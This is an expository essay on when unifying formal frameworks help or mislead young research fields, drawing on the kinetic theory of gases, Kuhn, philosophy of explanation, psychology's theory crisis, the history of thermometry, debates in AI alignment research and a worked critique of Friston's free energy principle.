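# When unifying formal frameworks help or mislead a young research field

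## What a unifying framework is and what it can do for a young field

A unifying framework is a set of formal concepts and principles proposed as a common basis for most or all of a field's questions. Newton's mechanics played this role in physics for about two centuries. Neuroscientists have since proposed several such frameworks for the brain, and computer scientists several for machine learning.

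Many unifying frameworks are proposed for young fields, which have no agreed concepts, instruments, standard problems or standards of success. Researchers must decide whether to help build a new framework, adopt it for their own problems or leave it alone, and reviewers and funders must decide whether to support it and for how long. These decisions are hard because the best evidence tends to come late. The first papers on a framework consist largely of definitions and of known results in new notation. At that stage, a framework that will speed the field up can look much like one that will impose a structure its subject does not have.

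### The terms, on the example of a gas

The ideal gas law is enough to separate several words that people often use interchangeably. Textbooks write it as

PV = nRT.

A formalism is the mathematics of a framework without the meanings of its symbols. As a formalism, the equation above just relates four variables and a constant. We can prove from it that halving V doubles P when n and T are fixed, without using any facts about gases.

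A bridging assumption links a symbol in the formalism to something people can observe or measure. Here P is the pressure on a gauge, V the volume of the vessel, T the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and n the amount of gas in moles, which a chemist can find by weighing the gas. R is a measured constant, about 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. These links make the equation a claim that could be false. It implies that one mole at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre vessel should press on the walls with about 100 kilopascals, roughly atmospheric pressure.

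A model is a simplified representation of some system. In the ideal gas model, molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other except when they collide. No real gas is like that, and the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the point where the gas turns to liquid. The range of validity of an idealised statement is the set of conditions under which it holds closely enough to be useful.

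A theory is a body of general claims about what some class of things is like and why it behaves as it does. According to the kinetic theory, gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, and the gas law follows in a few steps. Take a molecule of mass m in a cubic box of side L, moving towards one wall at speed v. It hits that wall once every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so its average push is mv²/L. Add up the pushes of N molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and assume that the molecules move equally in all three directions. The result is

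PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩,

where ⟨v²⟩ is now the average of the squared speed in all directions together. Temperature appears nowhere in this, because mechanics has no such concept. The physicist needs one more bridging assumption, that the average energy of motion of a molecule, ½m⟨v²⟩, equals (3/2)kT, with k a constant of nature. Only then does PV = nRT come out. That last step looks like a change of notation, yet without it the theory makes no claim at all about thermometers.

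The framework in this example is mechanics. Its concepts (mass, force, momentum, energy) and laws apply to gases, planets and falling stones. A physicist can use them without committing to any particular theory of what a gas is.

A framework also brings a choice of variables, and that choice can be wrong for a question even when every law is right. Suppose somebody recorded the path of each of the about 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas as the gas expanded into a larger vessel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that the record would still leave out a fact relevant to the explanation, namely that a great many other sets of paths would have ended in the same pressure. Pressure, volume and temperature capture that fact better than a list of the paths does.

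### Paradigms, and fields that lack one

Most discussion of a field's maturity borrows from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. A year among behavioural and social scientists at Stanford helped prompt his ideas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, he was struck that his colleagues there could not agree on the fundamental problems and practices of their disciplines, whereas natural scientists mostly could.

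Kuhn said that natural scientists had a paradigm, by which he meant the shared achievements and standards that teach members of a field what to work on and what counts as a solution. He used the word in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the community holds in common, including theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a piece of work that everyone treats as a model of how to do the science, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. An exemplar gives scientists new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging the answers. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving "normal science".

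A pre-paradigmatic field has no such consensus. Rival schools start from different foundations and spend much of their energy arguing about them. Without an agreed way to tell which facts matter, all facts seem about equally relevant, and researchers collect them more or less at random. On Kuhn's account, the period ends when one school solves a problem that the others share, so impressively that their members join it. When they accept the solution, they also come to agree on concepts, instruments and methods.

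That order of events matters when judging a framework. Researchers propose a framework, whereas a community already has a paradigm, which in Kuhn's account it gets from a solved problem. (Researchers also dispute whether a young field should be seeking a paradigm at all.) Kuhn acknowledged that scientists doing normal science push nature into a rigid set of concepts, and that they ignore or explain away many anomalies, meaning results that violate what the paradigm led them to expect. He thought this rigidity was useful overall, because a community with firm expectations makes detailed progress and eventually runs into anomalies it cannot ignore. It is less clear that rigidity helps a field that adopts it before anyone has solved the problem.

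Two young fields of AI research face this choice now. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks and how it produces their behaviour. A neural network computes its answers using a very large set of numbers that training adjusts automatically, and even the engineers who trained it cannot tell from those numbers how it reaches an answer. Interpretability researchers look for parts or patterns inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, then alter them to see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

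Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and reasoning are. Its researchers are motivated by AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes a field whose researchers agree fairly well on a cluster of problems but have no agreed concepts, theories or methods. Dovetail therefore states many of its own projects as searches for definitions.

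### Unification as a form of explanation

Some philosophers think that to unify facts is to explain them, which would be a reason beyond tidiness to want a single framework.

Michael Friedman argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that if the kinetic theory had yielded only the law relating pressure, volume and temperature, it would have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same premises also explain other behavior of gases. At a given temperature, the molecules of every gas have the same average energy of motion, so their typical speed is inversely proportional to the square root of their mass. An oxygen molecule weighs sixteen times as much as a hydrogen molecule, so hydrogen should diffuse about four times as fast, which is Graham's law. The premises also predict how much heat it takes to warm a gas. For helium, whose molecules are single atoms, it takes (3/2)R,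 or about 12.5 joules per mole per kelvin at constant volume. The theory therefore replaces three independent facts with one, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, plus the assumption linking temperature to molecular energy. The laws of mechanics also cover the orbits of planets and the fall of stones.

Friedman holds that understanding depends on the whole set of facts we accept. We understand more when fewer of those facts are basic, even if the basic ones are as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

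Laws are hard to count, because somebody could join the gas law, Graham's law, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman replied that two claims are separate when there can be sufficient grounds for accepting one that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. By that test the joined sentence still contains four claims, so joining them has not reduced their number. Friedman admitted that he had little helpful to say about what makes grounds independent, and critics soon found technical faults in his definition.

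Philip Kitcher, one of those critics, kept the idea but changed what to count. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher 1981) presented explanation as unification, and a longer essay in 1989 developed the account in terms of argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling the blanks and a record of which lines are premises and which follow from others. In one pattern from Mendel's genetics, a gene has two variants, A and a. Organisms with AA or Aa show one trait, and those with aa show another. Each parent passes on one of its two variants, each with probability ½. These premises are enough to derive the expected proportions among the offspring. If the blanks are filled with purple and white for the flowers of pea plants, a cross between two Aa plants is expected to give three purple plants to one white. The same steps apply when another trait is filled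 in. Kitcher thought that knowing a theory means having absorbed its patterns, which would explain why some students can recite Newton's laws and still fail the end-of-chapter exercises.

On Kitcher's account, a set of patterns unifies more when it yields more conclusions, it contains fewer patterns, and those patterns are more stringent. A pattern is more stringent when it is harder to fill in correctly. Kitcher did not say how to weigh these three criteria against each other.

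Stringency matters most when judging a framework, because without it the best unifier would be a pattern that fits everything. For example, "This is so, therefore this is so" derives every accepted statement from a single pattern. To exclude such patterns, Kitcher proposed disqualifying any pattern that could yield any sentence once its filling instructions were relaxed. Gijsbers (2011) showed in *Explanation and determination* that this rule is too weak. The pattern "x is bigger than the moon, therefore x is bigger than the moon" explains nothing, but it passes because it can only yield sentences about things bigger than the moon.

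Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, gives a more instructive case. He takes all the argument patterns that a science uses, puts "God willed that" in front of every premise, and adds the premise that whatever God wills happens. The new set yields the same conclusions from the same number of patterns, each as hard to fill in as before, and its patterns resemble one another more than the old ones did. By Kitcher's measure, it unifies at least as well as the original science. Kitcher had answered the worry about overzealous unifiers by saying that scientists would notice when no single pattern had true instances covering all their cases. That answer doesn't rule out Roland's case, because the new set keeps all the old patterns and only adds to them.

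The wrapper is an objection to a definition of explanation, and no physicist would be fooled by it, but respectable work can have a similar flaw. An author can restate every established result of a field in the vocabulary of a new framework, choosing a new meaning for the central quantity each time, and then point to the number of results covered. That number is not evidence for the framework, because the restatements rely entirely on the old results. Gijsbers concludes that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation, and the philosopher Margaret Morrison has also argued that a theory can unify without explaining.

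Friedman's example holds up rather well despite all this, because its premises could have led to wrong answers, and in one case they did. For gases whose molecules have two atoms and can rotate and vibrate, the classical reasoning gives a heat capacity of about 29 joules per mole per kelvin, but the measured value for common ones such as nitrogen is about 21 at room temperature. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain the discrepancy, because doing so required quantum mechanics.

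### How a framework can help and how it can mislead

People have long wanted one language for many questions, but for different purposes. Leibniz hoped for an algebraic symbolism in which opponents could settle their disputes by calculation. In the 1930s Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, had a much more modest aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007) recounts that he wanted a "universal jargon" that would let specialists work together on problems such as forest fires, which involve several sciences, without reducing any of those sciences to another. A framework might help specialists work together in this way even if it can't settle their disputes by calculation.

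A framework can help a young field in four ways:

- Authors who have to write their claims in symbols discover assumptions that they had been making without noticing.
- When two problems turn out to have the same form, researchers can carry a result or a method from one to the other.
- Members of rival schools get a common language, in which they can find out whether they disagree or only use different words.
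- Researchers with definite expectations can recognise an anomaly when they meet one.

It can also mislead in four ways:

- Its users may be able to fit it to any result after the fact, so that no result counts for or against it.
- The formal quantity at its centre may measure something other than the concept whose name it bears.
- Things that work differently can look alike in its notation, and researchers then stop asking about the difference.
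- Money, students and attention go into developing the formalism when experiments or rival approaches might have taught the field more.

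## Deciding whether the field is ready to be formalised

Before judging a particular framework, a researcher or funder has to decide whether the field can use one yet. Psychologists have been arguing about a closely related question. In 1978 Paul Meehl complained that theories in clinical, social and personality psychology rarely developed, and that psychologists eventually lost interest in them without confirming or refuting them. Psychologists revived his complaint under the name "theory crisis" after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky blamed part of the replication problem on the weak logical link between theories and the experiments meant to test them. If a theory doesn't strictly imply a result, failing to find that result is little evidence against the theory.

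Many psychologists have concluded that they should write their theories as equations or computer programs early on. Others think that large parts of psychology aren't ready for this. Both sides mostly discuss single theories, such as a theory of panic attacks, but a unifying framework has to serve a whole field. The arguments for waiting therefore apply more strongly to a framework than to a single theory.

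### The case for formalising early

The case for formalising a field has three premises: gaps and contradictions are easy to miss in verbal theories, a wrong formal model fails visibly, and shared symbols let people build on each other's work.

Guest and Martin, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, give the example of a shop that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. Many people assume that the two pizzas are more food, although they learned the formula for the area of a circle at school. The two small pizzas have a total area of 226 square inches, and the large one has 254. People can agree on every concept in a problem and still reason from different models, and they may not notice until somebody does the calculation.

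Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible hands and fine calipers*, give a more serious example. In 1986 the psychologist David Clark proposed that panic attacks come from a vicious circle. Someone notices a racing heart, takes it as a sign of danger, becomes more aroused because of the perceived danger, and so on. Robinaugh and colleagues wrote one half of the circle as

A(t+1) = A(t) + α(νT(t) − A(t)),

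where A is arousal, T is perceived threat, ν is how strongly threat drives arousal and α limits how fast arousal can change. To take made-up values, if α is 0.5 and ν is 1, a person with arousal 0.2 and perceived threat 0.8 will have arousal 0.5 at the next step. A second equation covers the effect of arousal on perceived threat, and a further process brings high arousal back down.

Clark's wording does not specify whether each of the two effects follows a straight line or an S-shaped curve, which stays almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Robinaugh and colleagues simulated all four possible versions of the theory. When both effects followed straight lines, a single increase in arousal left the simulated person moderately aroused and worried for the rest of the run, and ordinary fluctuations during the day grew into large, persistent swings. Only one version produced something like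 panic attacks, with long calm periods and sudden surges that died down again.

This is good evidence that the verbal theory was incomplete, but weaker evidence that the successful version explains panic, because the modellers set the midpoint of one S-shaped curve to a value they had already linked to panic vulnerability in earlier modelling.

Formalising a theory can make its failures visible, as it did for two theories of why romantic partners tend to resemble each other in attractiveness. One is that people look for a partner about as attractive as themselves. The other is that everybody pursues the most attractive partner available, and the most desirable people pair off with each other. Both seem to explain the resemblance. Robinaugh and colleagues simulated each theory and compared the results with data from 45 countries, where the average correlation between partners' attractiveness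 (measured across many traits) was 0.38. The first theory produced a correlation of 0.64 and the second 0.45. The first also failed to reproduce three other patterns in the data, including that more attractive people have more attractive ideal partners. Testing only whether the correlation was above zero would have favoured neither theory.

Robinaugh and colleagues conclude that it is better to be "precise and wrong" than imprecise. I would qualify this, because their own analysis traces some of the first theory's failure to the simulation's assumptions about how traits pass to the next generation. A formal model can make it obvious that something is wrong without showing which part.

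The same example supports the premise about shared symbols, since the simulation was adapted from one that another group had built. Psychologists rarely reuse verbal theories like this. The psychologist Walter Mischel joked that they treat theories like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use anyone else's. Finding out what a verbal theory implies often requires asking its author, who may not know.

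Equations help people build on each other's work only if those people can read them. Robinaugh and colleagues warn that theorists can use mathematics to intimidate critics, and can become complacent after an early success. Both dangers seem greater for a framework covering a whole field, because fewer people will know both its mathematics and all of its subjects.

### The case for waiting

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that psychology lacks, above all, robust phenomena. They define a phenomenon as a stable feature of the world that researchers infer from raw data and can detect in several independent ways. Darwin had many of these before he published his theory. Breeders saw the same patterns of changing traits in pigeons, cattle and dogs, and he also had evidence from the fossil record and the distribution of similar bird species across the Galápagos.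 Any theory of evolution had to fit all this evidence, which ruled out most possible theories.

Ego depletion is the supposed effect in which people who have just used self-control do worse on a second task that requires it. The standard explanation was that self-control draws on a limited resource, and hundreds of published studies seemed to support this. In 2016, many laboratories ran the same experiment together and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Researchers had never clearly defined self-control or validated the tasks they used to deplete it.

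A psychologist could easily have written precise equations for how the resource drains and recovers, but there might have been nothing for them to describe. As Eronen and Bringmann point out, formalising a theory does not produce more robust phenomena, make a questionnaire valid or help an experimenter change one mental state without changing others.

Eronen and Romeijn (2020) argue in *Philosophy of science and the formalization of psychological theory* that psychology has already adopted mathematics too early once, in the form of statistics. Early in the twentieth century, statistical methods helped psychologists defend their subject as a science. The methods also let them skip deciding what their concepts meant, because a large enough sample will make almost any difference between two groups statistically significant. Eronen and Romeijn propose putting more effort into what I have been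 calling bridging assumptions, and revising concepts and measurements together. They think formal theories may be premature until that work has produced a more solid conceptual basis.

Oude Maatman (2025) goes further in a later reply, *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*. Oude Maatman accepts that exact numerical predictions help, because few rival theories will predict the same number, but argues that a researcher with a poor instrument can blame any failed prediction on the instrument. Writing an equation for the measurement process makes its assumptions explicit, but doesn't make them true. To judge whether they are true, psychologists need to know what they are measuring and what else affects the reading, and they can work out much of this in words and diagrams.

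A risky prediction doesn't need an equation either. Oude Maatman gives the example of the double helix, which was a claim about the shape of a molecule. Meehl had used the same example to show that discoveries can depend on instruments, since Watson and Crick could not have worked out the structure until chemists could show that DNA always contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine.

This argument convinces me that formal modelling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good theory. Oude Maatman also thinks that adopting it too early could make things worse by drawing attention away from measurement. That's plausible, but he supports it mostly by argument and gives no example of a field where it clearly happened.

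Richard Nelson gives similar advice from economics, a field with more practice in formal theory. He and Sidney Winter used the term "appreciative theory" for an informal account, close to the evidence, of what is going on. In a passage from 1998 that *Formalization in Economics* reproduces, Nelson says that appreciative theory should be in reasonably good shape before anyone builds a formal model, because otherwise there is little to stop the modelling from "going amuck". He still accepts much of the case for formal models, and says that he has often learned a lot from formalising an argument, even before the model was finished, because doing so exposed gaps in the causal story.

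The two camps in psychology disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Eronen and Bringmann praise the effort to formalise the theory of panic, because solid evidence supports many of the phenomena and the modellers defined their concepts carefully. The camps still disagree about how much of psychology resembles the study of panic and how much resembles the study of ego depletion, and about what to do in areas like ego depletion.

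Robinaugh and colleagues would build a model even if it is bad, and use it to find out what to measure. When they formalised the theory of panic, they discovered that psychologists had hardly studied how perceived threat changes as arousal rises. This seems a good reason to build a small model early, provided that somebody then makes the measurements, though it isn't much of a reason to commit a whole field to one set of concepts.

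### Thermometers before thermodynamics

Temperature is now a standard example of a precise physical quantity, but the first people to measure it had neither a theory of heat nor a scale. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, traces how they managed, and Eronen and Romeijn summarise it.

Early investigators knew that liquids and air usually expand when heated, so they enclosed some liquid or air in a glass vessel and watched the level move. This instrument, a thermoscope, had no numbers and could only show that one thing was hotter than another. But that was enough for them to discover that the level always came to about the same place in boiling water, and to another fixed place in freezing water. They could then mark the two points, divide the distance between them into equal parts, and read off a number.

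With numbers, they could find the boiling and freezing points of other liquids. Those results led to better instruments and a better understanding of what the instruments measured. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, researchers use knowledge that may be faulty to reach a stage where they can correct the faults. Theory also contributed to this process. For example, physicists needed nineteenth-century theoretical work to make sense of absolute zero.

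This history supports delaying a general theory, but not all mathematics. The numerical scale came early and made new phenomena easier to find. Using it also required few assumptions, since someone can divide the distance between two marks into a hundred parts without deciding whether heat is a fluid or a kind of motion.

### Galvani, Volta and two flawed theories

In the 1780s the Italian physician Luigi Galvani found that a dissected frog's legs, hung from a metal hook, twitched when he touched them with another piece of metal. He concluded that the frog's body was producing electricity, which he called animal electricity. The physicist Alessandro Volta later suspected that the electricity came from the contact of two different metals and that the leg was only reacting to it.

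The currents were too small for the usual methods of detection, which relied on sparks and shocks. According to Leverage Research, an organisation that has studied how sciences begin, Volta knew that electricity causes a bitter taste on the tongue, so he touched his tongue with various pairs of metals instead. Some pairs produced the taste and others did not, which is hard to explain if the tissue is the source of the electricity. Volta then built the first battery by stacking alternating layers of zinc and copper, separated by cloth or cardboard soaked in brine, and got a strong, steady current.

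Neither man had the right theory. Galvani was wrong about his hanging frogs, but nerves and muscles do produce electricity, and the study of that electricity became its own science. Volta was right that the metals mattered, but he thought contact between them was enough to drive the current. In a battery, chemical reactions between the metals and the solution supply the energy.

Their theories were useful anyway, because each was definite enough to suggest what to try next, and they made different predictions about what would happen with different metals. A common mathematical framework for electricity in frogs and metals would have needed quantities such as current and voltage, which nobody could yet properly measure or even distinguish. I doubt it would have helped, and it might have settled the question of animal electricity too soon.

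Leverage Research deliberately chose its historical cases by starting from successful sciences and working backwards. The cases show that a field can make progress with informal and partly false theories, but not how often fields that work this way fail to make progress.

### Two traps for mathematically trained researchers

A warning about formalisation is more useful to some audiences than others. Much of psychology has too few formal theories, whereas AI alignment has attracted many people from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some of them have described two mistakes that their training makes them prone to.

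One trap is to settle on a definition too quickly and then study it instead of the concept it was meant to capture. Suppose a researcher wants to understand what it is for a system to be directed at a goal. Informal discussion is frustrating because every argument seems to depend on what the words mean, so the researcher writes down a formula with some plausible properties and starts proving theorems about it. Doing mathematics again is a relief, and the researcher can easily forget to check whether the formula fits the original idea. This is how a field ends up with ad hoc definitions, formulas that there is no particular reason to accept as the right measure of the concept. The usual remedy is to keep going back to the problems that made the concept interesting and test the definition on several of them.

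The other trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics:

- Complexity. Advanced mathematics looks like serious work, but most of the useful clarifications in alignment have needed only graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry or analysis. There may be exceptions, such as infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making under uncertainty that uses measure theory and functional analysis.
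- Elegance. A model that leaves out a crucial detail for the sake of elegance may still be a handy simplification, but it is not a full account of the concept.
- Generality. If every case of interest lives in ordinary Euclidean space, little is gained by finding the weakest axioms under which the result would still hold.

These standards also discourage newcomers, who may think that they need years of advanced mathematics before they can contribute.

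Researchers who come from philosophy, or from social sciences other than economics, are usually already suspicious of formal models and would do well to build more of them. This advice fits the debate in psychology, where the call to formalise is addressed to people who mostly don't use formal models.

### Should alignment try to become paradigmatic?

Some alignment researchers have understandably wanted their field to acquire a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. A trained reader in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, can tell what a new result contributes without knowing who wrote it, while readers in alignment have often had to guess from the author's name and a few keywords.

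The case against seeking a single paradigm depends on which form the paradigm would take. It could be a theory of some fundamental abstraction, such as agency, from which solutions would follow. But a field's first paradigm often can't handle the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and replacing it can take decades or centuries. Relying entirely on such a theory is risky if powerful AI may arrive soon. Alternatively, the field could agree on what kinds of AI systems it is concerned with and what counts as good behaviour, and then work only on solutions. That would cut short the research on whether those assumptions are right.

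The alternative proposal was to sort research by the question it addresses: what the AI systems will be like, what it means for them to behave well, or how to make them behave well, given some answer to the first two. Several paradigms could then coexist, as long as authors stated their assumptions.

Other alignment researchers made three objections to this:

- The proposal was itself an attempt to make the field more paradigmatic, since having a paradigm is a matter of degree. Its author agreed, and said that an earlier draft had argued exactly that.
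- Hardly anyone held the view under attack. Many people say that alignment lacks a paradigm and is confusing as a result, which is different from saying that it should get one quickly. The author had heard the stronger view only in private conversations.
- It was unclear what anyone should do differently. The author's answer was that splitting large research agendas into their separate assumptions would show where they really disagree.

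I think the most useful contribution was a separate argument based on Kuhn's point that a field gets its paradigm from a solved problem. Explaining one's outlook to the other schools is therefore not enough. A researcher who wants alignment to have a paradigm should ask members of several schools which problems they would be impressed to see solved, then try to solve one with their own methods. A framework's supporters can do this without first persuading anyone to adopt the framework.

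### Signs of readiness that a reader can check

The first step is to ask for a list of phenomena that people with no stake in the framework have reproduced, preferably by different methods. The number of supportive papers is a poor substitute, since ego depletion had hundreds. A model of one thing can rest on a short list, as the panic example shows, but a framework for the whole field needs phenomena from most of the areas it claims to cover.

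Readiness also depends on whether researchers can measure the important quantities with more than one instrument, and on what they do when the instruments disagree. In 1643 Antonius Rheita announced new moons of Jupiter and Saturn, and said that other astronomers could not see them because their telescopes were too weak. This was hard to refute because telescopes were handmade and differed in quality. The dispute lasted until 1647, when Johannes Hevelius, who claimed to have an even stronger telescope, convinced astronomers that the supposed moons were distant stars. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with depression. The many questionnaires for it often overlap little in content, and two patients can share the diagnosis without sharing a single symptom. Until researchers resolve this, it would be premature to build mathematical models that treat depression as one number.

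A final sign that a field is ready is that researchers have worked out several cases in detail and the cases seem to share a structure. For instance, constantly checking a phone and behaving well for sweets are both examples of reinforcement, in which a reward makes a behaviour more frequent. A shared notation is much weaker evidence of a shared structure. As Eronen and Romeijn note, the mathematics of networks applies to railways, brains and psychological symptoms alike, and nobody would infer that these work in the same way. The evidence is stronger if a method developed for one case has already solved a problem in another.

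A field with repeatable phenomena and decent instruments, but only one or two worked cases, is ready for small models of those cases. If other groups keep failing to reproduce the phenomena, money would probably do more good spent on experiments and instruments than on a framework.

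## Writing out what the framework claims: the free energy principle

Even in a field that is ready for a framework, nobody can test one without knowing what it commits its users to. A good way to find out is to write down its main statements and sort them into three kinds, all of which appeared in the gas example:

- A theorem follows from stated premises by mathematics alone. To test it, check the proof, then ask whether the premises hold for the systems of interest.
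- A bridging assumption links a symbol to something observable. To test it, ask whether the authors fixed the link before they saw the data, and whether another way of measuring the same thing gives the same answer.
- An empirical claim is about what happens in the world, and it could be false. To test it, make the observation, preferably one on which a named rival disagrees.

Textbooks have already done this sorting for the gas law. The sorting is harder for the free energy principle because a sentence such as "the brain minimises free energy" can belong to any of the three kinds, depending on what its author means.

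Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed some of the standard methods for analysing brain scans. He introduced the free energy principle with colleagues in 2006 and presented it in 2010 as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. Supporters later used it to explain how all organisms resist the natural tendency towards disorder (Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff). *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to organelles, organs, societies and any other bounded thing that organises itself.

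### Free energy, worked out once

Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle in the grass that a fox may have caused. The rabbit has a generative model, meaning a set of probabilities for hidden causes and for the observations they produce. In this model, the probability that a fox is nearby is 0.2. The probability of a rustle is 0.9 if a fox is nearby and 0.1 if not.

The total probability of a rustle is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The surprise of an observation is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the rustle's surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats. (A nat is like a bit, but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fox given the rustle is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

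This was easy because there were only two possible causes. With very many, adding up all the probabilities becomes impractical, and statisticians use variational free energy instead. They start from a trial belief q, which may be wrong, and compute

F = E_q[−ln p(o, θ) + ln q(θ)],

where o is the observation, θ is the hidden cause and E_q is an average weighted by the trial belief. If the rabbit gives a fox a probability of 0.5, then

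F = 0.5 × (−ln 0.18) + 0.5 × (−ln 0.08) + ln 0.5 ≈ 1.43 nats.

If the rabbit ignores the rustle and keeps its old belief of 0.2, F is 1.86. At the correct belief of 0.69, F is 1.35, which equals the surprise. Free energy is never lower than surprise, and the gap between them (0.08 nats for the belief of 0.5) measures how far the trial belief is from the correct one. So a system that lowers F by adjusting its belief comes closer to the answer Bayes' rule gives, without computing the total probability. It can also lower F by acting. If the rabbit hops to a place where it hears nothing, the surprise of that silence is only 0.30.

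Everything so far is a definition or a theorem, and none of it depends on facts about rabbits. The free energy in the formula isn't measured in joules, the belief is just a number, and surprise need not involve any feeling. To make a claim about real rabbits, a researcher would have to say what in the animal's brain corresponds to q.

### From a boundary to apparent inference

Friston's principle goes well beyond this formula. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) assume that a thing exists and ask what it must then do. They define a thing using a statistical concept called a Markov blanket.

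Divide the variables of some system into internal ones μ, external ones η and a set b in between. The set b is a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. A bacterium's membrane is a common example. Friston divides the blanket further into sensory states, which the internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which the external states do not directly influence.

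Friston has revised the argument from having a blanket to appearing to do Bayesian inference several times. One of the later versions goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the whole system as variables that drift according to fixed rules, with random noise on top.
2. Assume that it settles into a steady state, in which the probability of each configuration stays constant. An improbable configuration has high surprise.
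3. Rewrite the drift as movement towards less surprising configurations, plus circulation among equally surprising ones.
4. Assume that there is a blanket, so that the internal and active variables drift in a way that depends only on themselves and the sensory ones.
5. For each state of the blanket, find the most likely internal state and the probabilities of the various external states. Treat that most likely internal state as encoding those probabilities.
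6. Under this reading, the most likely internal state behaves like a belief that is moving towards lower free energy, as in approximate Bayesian inference.

This requires so little that even a rock qualifies, an example one defender of the principle gave in a comment on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a critical essay by Byrnes (2023). Heat passes between the air and the rock's core only through the rock's surface. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that when the surface is at 20 degrees, the core is most likely at 18 and the air at 23. Then a core at 18 degrees "encodes the belief" that the air is at about 23.

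The steady state and the blanket are premises that may fail for a given system. The pairing of internal states with beliefs links the core's temperature to a probability distribution that the modeller worked out. This looks like a bridging assumption, but it requires no new measurement, which is why the conclusion holds so widely and can't by itself distinguish a brain from a rock.

### A check of the proof

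The original version of this theorem had problems. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) goes step by step through Friston's 2013 argument, in which the actual internal state, not the most likely one, encodes the belief.

They found that supporters had been using two definitions of a Markov blanket. Under one, the internal and external variables never influence each other directly. Under the other, they are independent in the steady state once the blanket is known, as in the equation above. Neither definition implies the other. One counterexample has just four variables (one external, one sensory, one active and one internal) and no direct influence between inside and outside, but the two still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the blanket is held fixed, according to the published matrices. This can happen because fixing the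 blanket's present state doesn't fix its past states. The outside may have affected the blanket a moment ago, and the blanket may have then affected the inside before changing again.

The central theorem, which Friston called the free energy lemma, failed as well. According to the lemma, the internal and active variables always descend the free energy of some belief that depends only on the internal state. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems for which no such belief exists. If the belief can also depend on the blanket, the lemma becomes true but trivial, because one can define the belief as the correct answer.

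Biehl and colleagues found another flaw in the step from lower free energy to good inference. The original proof showed that the difference between the system's belief and the correct belief had zero slope, and concluded that the difference must be zero. This doesn't follow, because a constant difference of any size also has zero slope. They gave an example that satisfies the lemma even though the system's belief can be arbitrarily far from the correct one.

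Their results affect the more ambitious claim that agents which minimise free energy emerge in any system with a blanket, but not work that simply assumes an agent minimises free energy and studies what it would do. The researchers did not conclude that the whole approach was worthless.

### How supporters repaired the argument

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, had already replied to an earlier version of the critique. They accepted some of its observations but denied that any refuted the principle. They wrote that the principle applies only when both kinds of blanket are present and the first gives rise to the second. They acknowledged that early papers had not made this explicit, and called much of the criticism understandable for that reason. They found the possibly unlimited gap between beliefs unremarkable, treating it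 as a matter of exact versus approximate inference. This answer leaves it unclear how bad an approximation can be and still count as inference.

Supporters also changed the theorem. In newer versions, including the six steps above, the belief belongs to the most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples don't apply to this version. But they point out that this most likely state can be calculated from the blanket alone, so it is unclear whether the inside of the system holds any belief. The actual internal state may also spend little time near the most likely one.

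A more thorough repair replaces states with paths, which are whole histories of the variables. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that does not assume a steady state. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) explains why blankets are easier to get this way. If you know the blanket's entire history, you can treat it as a known force acting on two otherwise separate systems. Those systems are then independent if neither directly influences the other, and the problem of not knowing the blanket's past disappears. In systems large enough for the noise to average out, the actual internal path is also the most likely one.

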